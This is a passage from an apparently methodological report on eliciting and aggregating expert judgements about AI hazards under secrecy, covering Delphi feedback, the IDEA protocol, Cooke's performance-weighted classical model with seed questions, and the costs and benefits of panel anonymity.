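4. The experts read the counterarguments and give a final answer, and the facilitator takes the median.

The experts do not know who gave which answer. This protection also has drawbacks, which a later section covers. The experts don't have to agree at the end, because the median of their answers is used as the group's answer, however far apart they remain.

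If the experts are not allowed to share rationales, steps 3 and 4 repeat step 2. The experts see the group's numbers, such as the median and range, think again and give new numbers. Showing experts these numbers without the reasons behind them is called statistical feedback.

Statistical feedback helps a little. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, reported experiments in which students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac questions, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. In the main comparison, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions after feedback, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. Rethinking answers without feedback did not have this effect. In one such test the median improved on nine questions and got worse on nine, and in another it improved on four and got worse on seven.

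The wider record is also fairly good. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 2001 and counted twelve studies in which Delphi beat an average of independent answers, two in which it did worse and two ties. Against ordinary discussion groups, Delphi won five times and lost once, with two ties. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), Sackman had called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. The later studies address part of that criticism, but many of them, like Dalkey's, tested students on general-knowledge questions, and the students had no secret information to withhold from each other.

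Dalkey's explanation of why bare numbers help is useful for thinking about a secret panel. He divided the students into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. When the swingers moved towards the group's average, they pulled that average towards the holdouts' answers. This usually brought it closer to the truth, because the holdouts had been more accurate to begin with. In effect, the method relies on people who know more being less likely to change their answers.

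An expert who has had a secret briefing has a good reason not to change their answer. But among Dalkey's students, those who kept their answers tended to be near the median already, and those further from it were more likely to change, at least up to a point. If the briefing was alarming and nobody else has heard it, the briefed expert will start far from the median, so the procedure will put the most pressure on the person with the best evidence.

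### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi that ecologists and risk analysts developed for estimating quantities. The experts first research the question and answer it privately. The facilitator then shows them everyone's answers without names and leads a discussion, in which they compare evidence and clear up differences in how they read the question. The discussion is not meant to produce agreement. The experts then make a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these, often with equal weighting. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the protocol to estimate how AI changes the risk of cyberattacks.

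For a quantity, each expert answers four questions:

- What is the lowest plausible value?
- What is the highest plausible value?
- What is your best guess?
- How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The experts give the extremes before the best guess so that they think about both ends of the range before settling on a number. (For the probability of a single event, the protocol normally drops the fourth question.)

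Because experts choose their own level of confidence, the facilitator has to put their ranges on a common footing before comparing them. If an expert gives a lowest value $L$, a highest value $U$, a best guess $B$ and confidence $C$, the range at a standard level $S$ is

$$L' = B - (B - L)\frac{S}{C}, \qquad U' = B + (U - B)\frac{S}{C}.$$

Suppose the question is how many days a skilled team would need to build a working exploit with a certain model. An expert's best guess is 20 days, and she is 60% confident that the answer lies between 10 and 40. Rescaling her range to a standard confidence level of 80% widens it to about 7 to 47 days. This rescaling is only a rule of thumb, and it sometimes gives a negative lower end for a quantity that can't be negative.

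Asking for a range seems to help with accuracy too. In a similar experiment in 1968, Dalkey asked students for three values that divided their own uncertainty into quarters. In one group of 30, the median of the middle values became more accurate on ten questions after feedback and less accurate on one. There was no comparison group, and a second experiment gave a less clear result, so the evidence is encouraging but far from proof.

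When evidence is secret, ranges can also show how much of it an expert has without revealing what it is. The last section described two people who each put the chance of heads at 2/3, one after seeing a single toss and the other after seeing three heads in four. If they started with no idea of the coin's bias, the first should be 80% confident that its long-run rate of heads lies between 32% and 95%, and the second that it lies between 42% and 89%. A facilitator who sees these ranges can tell which of them has seen more tosses. This works less well with real experts, because a narrow range may come from a month of testing or from a confident temperament.

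Secrecy limits the discussion stage most, but experts can still agree on what "broken" or "working exploit" means and argue about public evidence. Sometimes a disagreement that seems to come from secret evidence comes from different definitions, and the experts can discover this without sharing the evidence.

### The median as an anchor

Anchoring is the tendency to give an estimate too close to a number one has just seen, even an irrelevant one. In the best-known demonstration, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

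A group median is a better guide than a random number, and an expert who knows less than her colleagues should move towards it. But without their reasons, she cannot judge how far to move. Dalkey found that how much students changed their answers depended on both their distance from the group's median and their distance from the true answer. The influence of the true answer suggests that the students had some knowledge they had not used the first time, but the median's influence was much stronger.

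False group statistics can also pull panellists' answers toward them. In a 1970s experiment, US Air Force officers took part in a Delphi, and the experimenter falsified the group's statistics for half of the statements. The false numbers largely moved the officers' answers to where the experimenter wanted them, and extra rounds strengthened the effect. Following the numbers would often have been sensible if they had been genuine, and the officers were given no reasons to check them against. *The Delphi Technique*, an undated article from the US National Security Agency, warns that the people who tabulate the answers can distort the feedback, consciously or by accident. On a secret panel, few people would be able to notice such a distortion.

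Honest feedback can do harm too. The five experts from earlier sections put the chance of an attack at 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 60%. Suppose that only the fifth has had a briefing, and the facilitator tells them all that the median is 5%. If everyone moves halfway towards it, the answers become 3.5%, 5%, 5%, 7.5% and 32.5%.

The median is still 5%, but the mean has fallen from 16.4% to 10.7%. After another such round, it is below 8%. A company that had promised to act when the mean reached 10% would no longer act, although nobody has learned anything about the attack.

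### Does convergence signal accuracy?

Dalkey's results partly support people's tendency to trust a group that agrees, when its members' first answers are independent. On average, the error of the group's median rose in proportion to the spread of the first-round answers. The correlation was weak for single questions (0.26), but the spread was more useful when combined with the students' average confidence. On the questions where the group felt most confident, the median was off by a factor of about 1.15 when the answers were closest together and nearly five when they were furthest apart.

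Agreement after feedback is weaker evidence than agreement before it. Between the first and second rounds, the spread shrank a great deal but the error only a little, so the same amount of agreement went with a larger error than before. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. Dalkey (1968) reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that the narrowing happens mainly between the first and second rounds. A facilitator should therefore keep the first-round answers and report their spread beside the final one. If RAND had reported only "167 to 360", a general would not have known that the same seven people had earlier differed by a factor of a hundred.

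Even first-round agreement can mislead if everyone has read the same briefing, and experts can also agree for unrelated reasons. One may give an attack a 5% chance because the model failed a test, and another because she thinks nobody capable of the attack would want to carry it out. If they heard each other's reasons, both would probably lower their estimates. Sustainability Methods, a wiki on research methods, quotes a warning from the standard Delphi handbook that failing to pursue such reasons can lead to "dangerously false results". The handbook, Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975), also warns that if the facilitator ignores dissenters, they may get discouraged and drop out, and the remaining experts then produce an artificial consensus. A briefed expert who is not allowed to explain her reasoning seems likely to drop out.

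### What reasons add

The early experiments found no benefit from sharing reasons. In one of Dalkey's, students whose second answers fell outside the middle half of the first-round answers wrote down their reasons. The experimenters sent the whole group a summary of these reasons with the usual statistics, while a comparison group received only the statistics. The reasons did not make the answers more accurate. In another experiment that circulated reasons, the answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse afterwards, but it had no comparison group.

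Later results are more favorable to sharing reasons. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some forecasters other people's reasons, gave others only statistics, and had a third group simply answer again. Those who received reasons changed their forecasts less often, but their changes tended to be better. In 2011, Fergus Bolger and colleagues asked whether Delphi improves accuracy or merely induces consensus, and found that the majority's opinion had the strongest influence on whether people changed their minds. Together, these results suggest that reasons help people decide when to resist the majority, though people often follow it anyway.

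The content of the reasons probably matters more than whether any are given. Dalkey pointed out that his students had only exchanged opinions, and that hard information might work differently. *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970) tested this by adding one relevant fact to the median and quartiles. Accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount, and the students changed more of their answers. A student's reasons for guessing the number of telephones in Africa are mostly ones the other students could have thought of themselves, whereas a company tester's reasons may include a result that nobody else on the panel has seen. The experiment with the added fact is therefore closer to the situation of a panel on hazardous AI. The early experiments, in which withholding reasons did almost no harm, are a poor guide to how much secrecy harms such a panel.

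### Information that only one member holds

Lifting the restrictions would not be enough to make experts pool what they know. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. They had written the profiles so that one candidate was clearly the best. When every student read the full profiles, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. In another version, each student saw all of the best candidate's bad points but only a few of the good ones. Each group still had all the information between its members, who were free to share it, but only 24% chose the best candidate.

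The groups mostly talked about what everybody already knew, partly because a fact that four people know has four chances to come up and a fact that one person knows has only one. People also tend to argue for the choice they arrived with, and other members can confirm a shared fact but have to take an unshared one on trust.

Secrecy makes each of these problems worse. The facts that only one expert knows are likely to be the restricted ones, so she can't share them with the group. If she hints at them, nobody can confirm them. The discussion then turns to public evidence, and everyone may leave thinking they have covered the subject thoroughly.

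Written questionnaires offer a partial remedy, because a facilitator can ask every expert what they know that the others probably don't. A facilitator cleared to see all the answers can also notice when two facts belong together. In the last section's example of an exploit that works on only one version of a program, she would see at once whether the versions matched. The NSA's article describes a further obstacle inside intelligence agencies, where the people with the technical knowledge are usually too junior to be asked for a judgement, and those senior enough depend on others for their data. Choosing a panel by rank could therefore exclude the only person who has read the test logs.

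### Substitutes for a full rationale

An expert who isn't allowed to give her reasons may still be able to describe them. She could state what type of evidence she has (a test she ran, a document, a second-hand report, or general reasoning), give a code number for each document, and say how much each item changed her view. The natural measure of that change is the likelihood ratio from the last section, the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds.

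Suppose a panel has agreed on a base rate of 5%, and an expert says 60%. Her evidence must have multiplied the odds by about 28. She attributes a factor of roughly ten to document 14 and roughly three to a test she ran herself. A colleague who has also read document 14, and also gave it a factor of ten, estimates 34%. If he treated all her evidence as new, he would count document 14 twice and move to 94%. Because she labeled her sources, he knows to apply only the factor of three, and moves to about 61%. The labels prevent double counting without revealing what the document or the test contained.

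None of the experiments above tested labels of this kind, so the case for them rests on the arithmetic. The strength rating is the least dependable of the labels. Dalkey asked students to rate their own confidence or competence, and found that those with high ratings were no more accurate as a group than all the students together. According to the NSA's article, self-ratings may measure ego as much as expertise. A whole group's average rating did predict the accuracy of its answer, so a facilitator could reasonably use the ratings to judge the panel's answer, but not to pick out its best members. The type of evidence and the document codes are more dependable, because the facilitator can check them against a record of who has read which documents.

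Another option is to release one fact from the secret file. The 1970 experiment suggests that a single relevant fact can be more useful than a page of opinions, and some facts, such as whether an attack needs physical access to the target, may be safe to share among the panel even when the method is not. But as the NSA's article points out, whoever chooses the fact can steer the answer, and busy experts who receive facts with the question may not look for their own. If a company picks the fact about its own model, the panel has good reason to ask what else was in the file. It would be safer to let experts who disagree nominate one fact each.

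Facilitators could also circulate considerations without anybody's conclusions, as Dalkey and Helmer did in the first study. A question such as "Does your estimate allow for the attack becoming cheaper?" may prompt an expert to correct an oversight without giving her a number to drift towards. The question has to be fairly general, because "Have you considered 256-bit curves?" would reveal what the NSA and the companies declined to confirm. Including some considerations unrelated to the secret evidence would make the list less revealing but take more of the experts' time.

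Giving participants vaguer statistics does not seem to help. Dalkey hoped that students would be less drawn to the median if they were told only where their own answers ranked in the group, since they would have no number to aim at. When Dalkey and colleagues tried this in 1970, it worked no better than giving students the median and quartiles.

All of these substitutes depend on the expert having understood her evidence correctly. If she reports "a test I ran myself, strong evidence of safety", her colleagues can't see that she gave the model too few attempts or left out a tool that an attacker would use. If she had shared her full rationale, one of them might have spotted the mistake quickly. When the evidence is secret, only a second person with access who reads the same file can catch it.

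## How does Cooke's classical model weight experts, and can it be used here?

In Cooke's classical model, experts answer the target question and a set of seed questions, whose answers the facilitator can check. Those who do better on the seed questions get more influence on the final answer, which is called performance weighting. The method requires only numbers from the experts, so a panel can use it even when they may not explain their reasons. Cooke and colleagues first proposed the scores used for weighting in 1988, and by 2015 analysts had applied the model in almost 80 commissioned studies, on subjects such as nuclear accidents, volcanoes and invasive fish.

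### Scoring accuracy

For each unknown quantity, an expert gives three values, which she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being at or above the true value. Suppose a seed question is how many of 100 planted software flaws an AI model found in an unpublished test. An expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 thinks there is a 5% chance that the model found 20 or fewer, a 50% chance that it found 50 or fewer, and a 5% chance that it found more than 80. Her three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

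One question can't show whether those probabilities are right, but a set of them can. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out the calculation. If $s_1$ to $s_4$ are the shares of the $N$ true values that fell in each interval, and $p_1$ to $p_4$ are 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, the gap between the two is

$$T = 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}.$$

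$T$ is zero when the shares match perfectly, and it grows as they diverge. (An empty interval adds nothing to the sum.) If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, $T$ roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve that shows how large such gaps become through luck alone. The accuracy score is the probability that luck would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed:

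$$\text{Accuracy} = P(\chi^2_3 \ge T).$$

Here are two experts who have each answered the same ten seed questions:

| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | $T$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

Expert A's score is the highest possible on ten questions. An expert whose ranges contained all ten true values, five on each side of the median, would score only 0.55, because one in ten true values should fall outside the ranges.

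Expert B was 90% sure of each range, but only two of the ten true values fell inside. B is overconfident, giving ranges that are too narrow for what B knows. B has no bias towards high or low answers, since four true values fell above the ranges and four below, and B's medians may be quite good. But if a company had treated B's 95% value as a nearly worst case, the true value would have exceeded it four times in ten.

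Overconfidence is common among real experts. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015 were statistically accurate. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) recomputed the scores of 453 experts in 45 published studies and found that 75% of the experts scored below 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical rejection.

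### Scoring informativeness and setting the weights

Very wide ranges can be well calibrated and still of little help, so the model also scores informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the facilitator takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If $r_k$ is the share of this background range that an expert's interval $k$ takes up, her score on the question is

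$$\text{Information} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k},$$

and the facilitator averages this over the questions. Suppose the background range for the question about software flaws is 0 to 100. If expert A answers 20, 50 and 80, A's score is 0.23. If expert B answers 45, 50 and 55, B's is 1.76, nearly eight times higher. The true answer does not affect this score, except through the ends of the background range, so experts can raise it just by giving narrower ranges.

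The weight is the product of the two scores, provided the accuracy score reaches a cut-off $\alpha$:

$$w = \begin{cases}\text{Accuracy} \times \text{Information} & \text{if Accuracy} \ge \alpha\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the information scores above are typical of all ten questions, A's weight is about 0.19 and B's about 0.000009, so A has some 20,000 times as much influence even without a cut-off. Cooke meant accuracy to dominate the weights. Accuracy scores vary far more between experts than information scores do, so informativeness matters mostly when experts are similarly accurate.

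To choose the cut-off, the facilitator tries different values, combines the remaining experts' answers each time, and scores the combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The facilitator then uses the cut-off that gives the highest product of the two scores. The result often depends on very few people. In more than a third of the 33 studies, the best combination had the same scores as the single best expert. Cooke points out that the other experts added nothing to the score in these cases, which doesn't mean they were bad.

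The facilitator then takes a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their 5%, 50% and 95% values instead can produce a badly overconfident result. If one expert is sure that building an exploit takes about 10 days and another is sure it takes about 100, averaging their values gives a narrow range around 55 days, which both consider nearly impossible. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities. In 18 of the 33 studies, averaging the values with equal weights gave a combination so overconfident that its accuracy score was below 0.05.

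### How much ten questions can show

Expert B is an easy case. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) calculates how well the score detects an expert whose 90% ranges catch 60% of true values, which is still severe overconfidence. On ten seed questions, such an expert has only a 54% chance of scoring below 0.05, and a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated expert. On five questions, the chance of outscoring the perfectly calibrated expert rises to 24%.

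Milder overconfidence is even harder to detect. Even 50 seed questions are too few to distinguish a perfectly calibrated expert from one whose 90% ranges contain 80% of true values. That mildly overconfident expert would, on average, produce Expert A's pattern of 1, 4, 4, 1, so A's excellent score doesn't show that A is well calibrated. Most studies use about ten seed questions, which is enough to identify badly calibrated experts but not to rank the rest.

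### The dispute over performance weighting

In early tests of the model, performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that these tests judged the model by its own scores, on the same seed questions that had set the weights. Good results on those questions therefore don't prove that the weights were well chosen.

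In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested how the model performs on questions that weren't used to set the weights. For each of 14 studies, Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in nine studies, which could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng later applied the same procedure to 40 studies and found no significant difference between the two.

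In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) replied that removing single questions is unfair to performance weighting. He later used a coin example to explain that each removal shifts weight towards the expert who did worse on the removed question. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have the same weight and their combined probability of heads is 50%. If we remove one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined probability of tails falls to 32%. The procedure then tests this combination on the removed tail.

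This bias is real, but it exists only because the weights are so sensitive to single questions. In a study of how radioactive material spreads in the air, one expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100% depending on which of the 23 seed questions was removed. That sensitivity should worry a facilitator with ten seeds, whatever the right way to test the model.

Cooke preferred to split the seeds in half, set the weights on one half and test them on the other. Performance weighting won 20 of 26 such tests. The most thorough version of this approach is in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), which covers the 33 studies since 2006, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds. Colson and Cooke tried every way of splitting each study's seeds, and based their main result on the splits that used 80% of the seeds to set the weights and the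 rest to test them.

Performance weighting beat equal weighting on held-out questions in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, the chance of at least that many wins would be about one in a thousand. The combined score for performance weighting was typically 1.44 times that of equal weighting, compared with 3.36 times when the weights were tested on the same questions used to set them. Testing on the same questions can be misleading. In a study of the effectiveness of surgery, performance weighting scored 0.61 on those questions against 0.36 for equal weighting, but it got less than half the score of equal weighting on held-out questions. It also lost, more narrowly, in the ice-sheet study.

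The advantage came entirely from informativeness. On held-out questions, the performance-weighted answers were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their accuracy score was only about three quarters as high. Multiplying these two ratios gives roughly 1.5, close to the overall advantage. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of accuracy small, given how widely these scores vary. For many scientific purposes, a much narrower range is worth that loss. I would be slower to accept it for a hazardous capability, because a range that is too narrow may leave out the outcome the panel was set up to warn about.

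The result also depends on a score that Cooke designed, so a different measure is useful. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues earlier analyzed 62 studies and found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of predictions on held-out questions. The 75 million predictions reused the same few hundred questions in different combinations, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be. An older comparison had found no significant difference between the medians.

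Clemen had also asked whether the scores reward experts for honesty on each question. They don't quite, because they depend on the pattern over the whole set. Suppose an expert knows all ten answers and gives narrow ranges that contain them, with five answers above her medians and five below. Her accuracy score is 0.55. If she deliberately misses two, one on each side, it rises to 0.83. Cooke guarantees only that, in the long run, experts do best when their stated probabilities match the overall frequencies they expect.

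Cooke defends his method by arguing that scoring each question separately has worse faults, and he gives the example of two weather forecasters. Both give a 5% chance of rain on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains on exactly the stated share of days. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17, despite being badly calibrated.

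Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would rightly prefer the second forecaster, so the example doesn't settle which score is better in general. But Cooke's model is meant for users who need to take probabilities at face value, such as a company that has promised to act at 10%. The second forecaster's probabilities can't be read that way, because 45% meant that it would not rain.

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe made a broader objection in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), arguing that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because it is so hard to build a reliable and valid measure of expertise. In a reply of the same title, Cooke (2015) complained that they had ignored extensive public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe answered that only experiments could settle the matter.

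The public data make it hard to argue that seed scores predict nothing. But they mostly show that performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others in the same study, which usually come from the same field and often from the same source. As Colson and Cooke acknowledge, analysts can rarely test the weights on target questions, because the true answers seldom become known. For a panel on AI hazards, the most important step is therefore the one with the least evidence, from seed questions to target questions.

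### What the weights can and cannot do under secrecy

Unlike Delphi, Cooke's model does not use the experts' reasons. A facilitator can score a government cryptographer and a company tester on the same seed questions without learning what either has read. If the seed questions are public, outsiders can check the scores.

However, the weights measure how well experts express uncertainty, not whether they have seen the secret file. Of the five experts from earlier sections, only the fifth, who gave the attack a 60% chance, has had a briefing. The model can weight probabilities as well as ranges once it has the seed scores. If she did as badly on the seeds as expert B, her 60% would be dropped from the answer, along with everything she learned in the briefing. If she did best, the optimised answer might be just her 60%, with no influence from the other four experts.

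A variant of the model, called item weights, partly solves this problem. The facilitator calculates informativeness separately for each question, so an expert has more influence where her range is narrower. Suppose two experts with equal accuracy scores would both answer a target question with 20, 50 and 80. One then receives a briefing and changes her answer to 45, 50 and 55. Her share of the weight on that question rises from 50% to almost 90%, although she has disclosed only her range. Her seed score gives the others some reason to believe that she narrows her ranges only when she knows more. They have less reason to believe this if all the seeds were about public matters and she tends to overrate secret information.

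Performance weighting also does not account for experts relying on the same evidence. If three experts with excellent records all rely on one misleading briefing, they will together dominate the panel's combined estimate.

### Finding seed questions

The method depends on finding seeds that resemble the target. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, rank seeds by whether they come from the target's subject or a neighbouring one, and by whether their results already exist. The best seeds are on the same subject and have results still to come, since no expert can know the answers yet. Existing results from a neighbouring subject are a last resort.

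For many AI hazards, the most closely matched seed questions would come from unpublished evaluation results. Hanea and Nane give a similar example from public health, in which seed questions for a panel on future Salmonella outbreaks come from confidential reports of past ones. An AI company could ask experts how many tasks in a private hacking test its last model completed, or how long its testers took to build a certain exploit, and then ask the same about a new model.

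These seeds have several drawbacks:

- Panellists who work for the company may remember the results, and the model would then reward memory as if it were judgement.
- The company chooses which results to offer. If it picks tests on which its models did surprisingly badly, experts who worry less will score better and gain influence over the target question.
- The question itself can reveal a secret, such as the fact that a company has tested its model against a particular kind of system.
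- The recorded answer may be too low because the testers stopped early, in which case an expert who correctly judged the model's full ability would lose points.

A facilitator can reduce the selection problem by asking a company for a complete list of test results and drawing seed questions from that list at random. The company may agree to share the full list only if the facilitator is a cleared reviewer.

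Trials still under way avoid the problem of memory. If a laboratory is measuring uplift among novices, the facilitator can ask the panel to predict the result before anyone knows it. The section on experts' accuracy describes forecasts of wet-lab trials that could serve as seeds of this kind. The main difficulty is that a trial may take months, while a company may have to decide about a release within weeks. There are also few such trials. Members of a standing panel could accumulate scores over several years, but their early scores would concern models much weaker than the ones they later had to judge.

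Many public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI models) are available, and they give results quickly. Experts can predict the scores of a model due out next month, and anyone can check the results. But benchmark scores tend to move together. If the next model is much stronger than expected, it will probably beat expectations on coding, mathematics and biology at once, and every expert's ranges will be too low.

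Calleo studied this problem for seeds in general. The chi-square test assumes that seeds are independent, so when they share a common cause, it counts one surprise as many separate mistakes. In simulations with 100 strongly related seeds, the usual score fell below 0.05 for 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, instead of the expected 5% or so. In three real studies, on political violence, terrorism, and oil and economic growth, 18 to 21 seeds carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though these estimates varied a good deal with the assumptions. Adding more seeds of the same kind has limited value. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of seeds is worth more than about 15 independent ones.

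Suppose that a new model does better than expected, and the true values for ten benchmarks fall 0, 1, 5 and 4 across an expert's four intervals. Her accuracy score is 0.002. If the ten benchmarks are worth only five independent questions, we should use $N = 5$ in the formula, with the same shares, and her score rises to 0.06. That score no longer marks her as a very poor expert, but the facilitator also has only half as much evidence for telling good experts from bad ones.

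The correction could also excuse an expert who always underestimates AI progress, a bias that a panel on hazards badly needs to detect. With results from only one model, nobody can tell whether the expert has this bias or the model was a surprise. Calleo estimates the dependence in a way that tries not to mistake bias for bad luck, but concedes that one set of results cannot fully separate them. Using benchmarks from different developers, dates and subjects would help more. In Calleo's simulations, combined forecasts based on the corrected scores did about as well as those based on the usual scores or slightly worse, so the correction is more useful for judging experts fairly than for improving the combined forecast.

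### From seed questions to rare catastrophes

There seems to be no published test of whether experts' seed scores predict their accuracy on rare AI hazards. The nearest AI study, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), treats several language models as the experts and weights them by Cooke's method, with benchmark questions as seeds. Raising the number of seeds per subject from five to fifty improved the combined accuracy from 85.85% to 87.42%. This gain is modest, even though the test was very favourable to the method because the seeds and targets came from the same benchmark.

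Performance weighting has had mixed results in studies of other dangers. In a panel on how people respond to different doses of bioterror agents, it scored twice as high as equal weighting on held-out questions. In one of Calleo's case studies, on political violence, all 15 experts who had answered every seed scored below 0.001, and as a group they still did poorly after allowing for related seeds. The usual method still gave 98% of the weight to one of them. Weights are only relative, so a panel of poor experts will produce an answer that looks as authoritative as any other unless the facilitator also reports the accuracy scores.

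The panels' subjects may explain the difference between them. Dose and response are biological quantities, while political violence depends on what people decide to do. Many AI hazards involve both. The chance that a model helps someone carry out a biological attack depends on the model's ability, laboratory work and whether anybody wants to try, and an expert may be good at judging only one of these. Hanea and Nane recommend balancing the seed questions across disciplines, or using separate panels if resources allow.

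They also advise asking seed questions in exactly the same format as the target question, since skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another. They cite studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. This suggests that giving good ranges for benchmark scores is weak evidence that someone can judge the probability of a catastrophe.

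Sometimes the facilitator can turn the target into a quantity. For example, a panel could estimate what the attack on the P-256 curve would cost today, instead of whether outsiders will recover a key by a certain date. The seeds could then be the costs of other attacks on encryption. This gives the target and the seeds the same format, but it leaves out whether anyone else will find the method and use it.

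Scoring experts directly on rare yes-or-no events is hardly practical. If one expert gives each event a 1% probability, another gives it 0.1%, and the first is right, the facilitator would need about 300 independent questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one event happen.

The seed questions also leave part of each expert's range untested. They check whether about one true value in twenty lies above the 95% value, but not how far above it the truth might be. The model spreads the last 5% of probability evenly up to the end of the background range, which with the usual setting lies only 10% beyond the panel's most extreme values. If those values for the damage from an attack are zero and $1 billion, the combined answer gives no chance of damage above $1.1 billion. A facilitator can choose a wider range or a logarithmic scale, but the probability of the worst outcomes is then determined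 by a choice that no seed question has tested.

Seed questions are still worth asking on a secret panel because they can identify an expert as overconfident as B, whom a facilitator might otherwise trust because of their clearance and confident manner. But they are a poor basis for giving one high-scoring expert nearly all the weight, particularly if ten benchmark results provide only as much information as five independent ones. A facilitator could report the performance-weighted and equally weighted answers side by side, with the number of experts behind each. If only one answer is above the level at which the company has promised to act, the decision depends on how closely the seed questions resemble the target question, and the decision-makers should know that.

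## What does anonymity protect, and what does it cost?

An expert can be anonymous to some people and known to others. In a Delphi panel, the other experts don't know which answers are hers, but the facilitator does, and her employer and the public may find out later. These groups put different kinds of pressure on her, so a promise of anonymity means little unless the facilitator specifies what will be hidden from whom.

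### Anonymity towards fellow experts

Hiding names from the rest of the panel mainly removes the pressure of rank. A junior tester may not want to contradict a famous cryptographer. Rastogi, Song and colleagues measured this pressure at a 2022 AI conference (*A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, 2024). Reviewers there scored each paper alone and then discussed it online, and the researchers randomly assigned papers and reviewers to discussions with or without names. Among papers that had both senior and junior reviewers, the final decision was closest to a senior reviewer's first score 50% of the time when reviewers could see names, and 40% when they couldn't.

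Junior reviewers posted about equally often whether or not they were anonymous, while senior reviewers posted somewhat more when anonymous. The discussions were equally polite. The trial could not show whether anonymity improved the decisions, because nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance. Older experiments with anonymous group-decision software give some reason to doubt that it did, since anonymity brought more contributions, especially critical ones, but did not reliably improve the groups' performance.

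When some of the evidence is secret, hiding the names of panel members also hides which answers may draw on it. If colleagues knew that an answer of 60% came from the one member with a security clearance, they would have a reason to take it seriously. The facilitator could label the answer "has read the restricted file", but if only one member has read it, the label identifies that member.

### Anonymity towards the facilitator

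An answer is confidential if the facilitator could trace it but promises not to reveal who gave it, and fully anonymous if even the facilitator cannot trace it. People seem to notice the difference. In *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) surveyed 611 British military personnel in Iraq and gave every second person a form that asked for a name and service number. They assured everyone that commanders would not see individual answers, and said they would store names separately. Even so, five people with named forms (1.7%) reported symptoms of probable post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with fifteen with anonymous forms (4.8%). The difference for more common disorders was not statistically significant.

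An expert bound by a non-disclosure agreement or a clearance also has to worry that somebody might treat her estimate as a disclosure. A facilitator who knows her name can promise confidentiality, but a court may still demand the records. Full anonymity removes much of that legal risk.

Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012) point out in *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* that more admissions do not prove more accuracy. A British Psychological Society summary quotes their warning that guaranteeing anonymity may encourage students to complete surveys half-heartedly. Experts on a hazard panel probably care more about the subject than students filling in a form for course credit, but they are busy and may also rush their answers.

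Full anonymity greatly limits what the facilitator can do. The facilitator cannot match an expert's answers to her seed scores, so performance weighting is impossible without some kind of code. The facilitator also cannot check who has read which documents, look for conflicts of interest, stop someone from answering twice, or ask follow-up questions. One AI company asked such questions when some employees' answers implied more risk.

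Randomized response is a compromise for yes-or-no questions. As the review *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* describes it, each person tosses a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully or mark "yes" regardless. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but over many people the false ones average out. Ten experts are too few for this. If one of the ten would truthfully say "yes", the estimate of that 10% share would have a standard error of 30 percentage points. In the study that the review discusses, the technique also produced no more admissions than direct questions.

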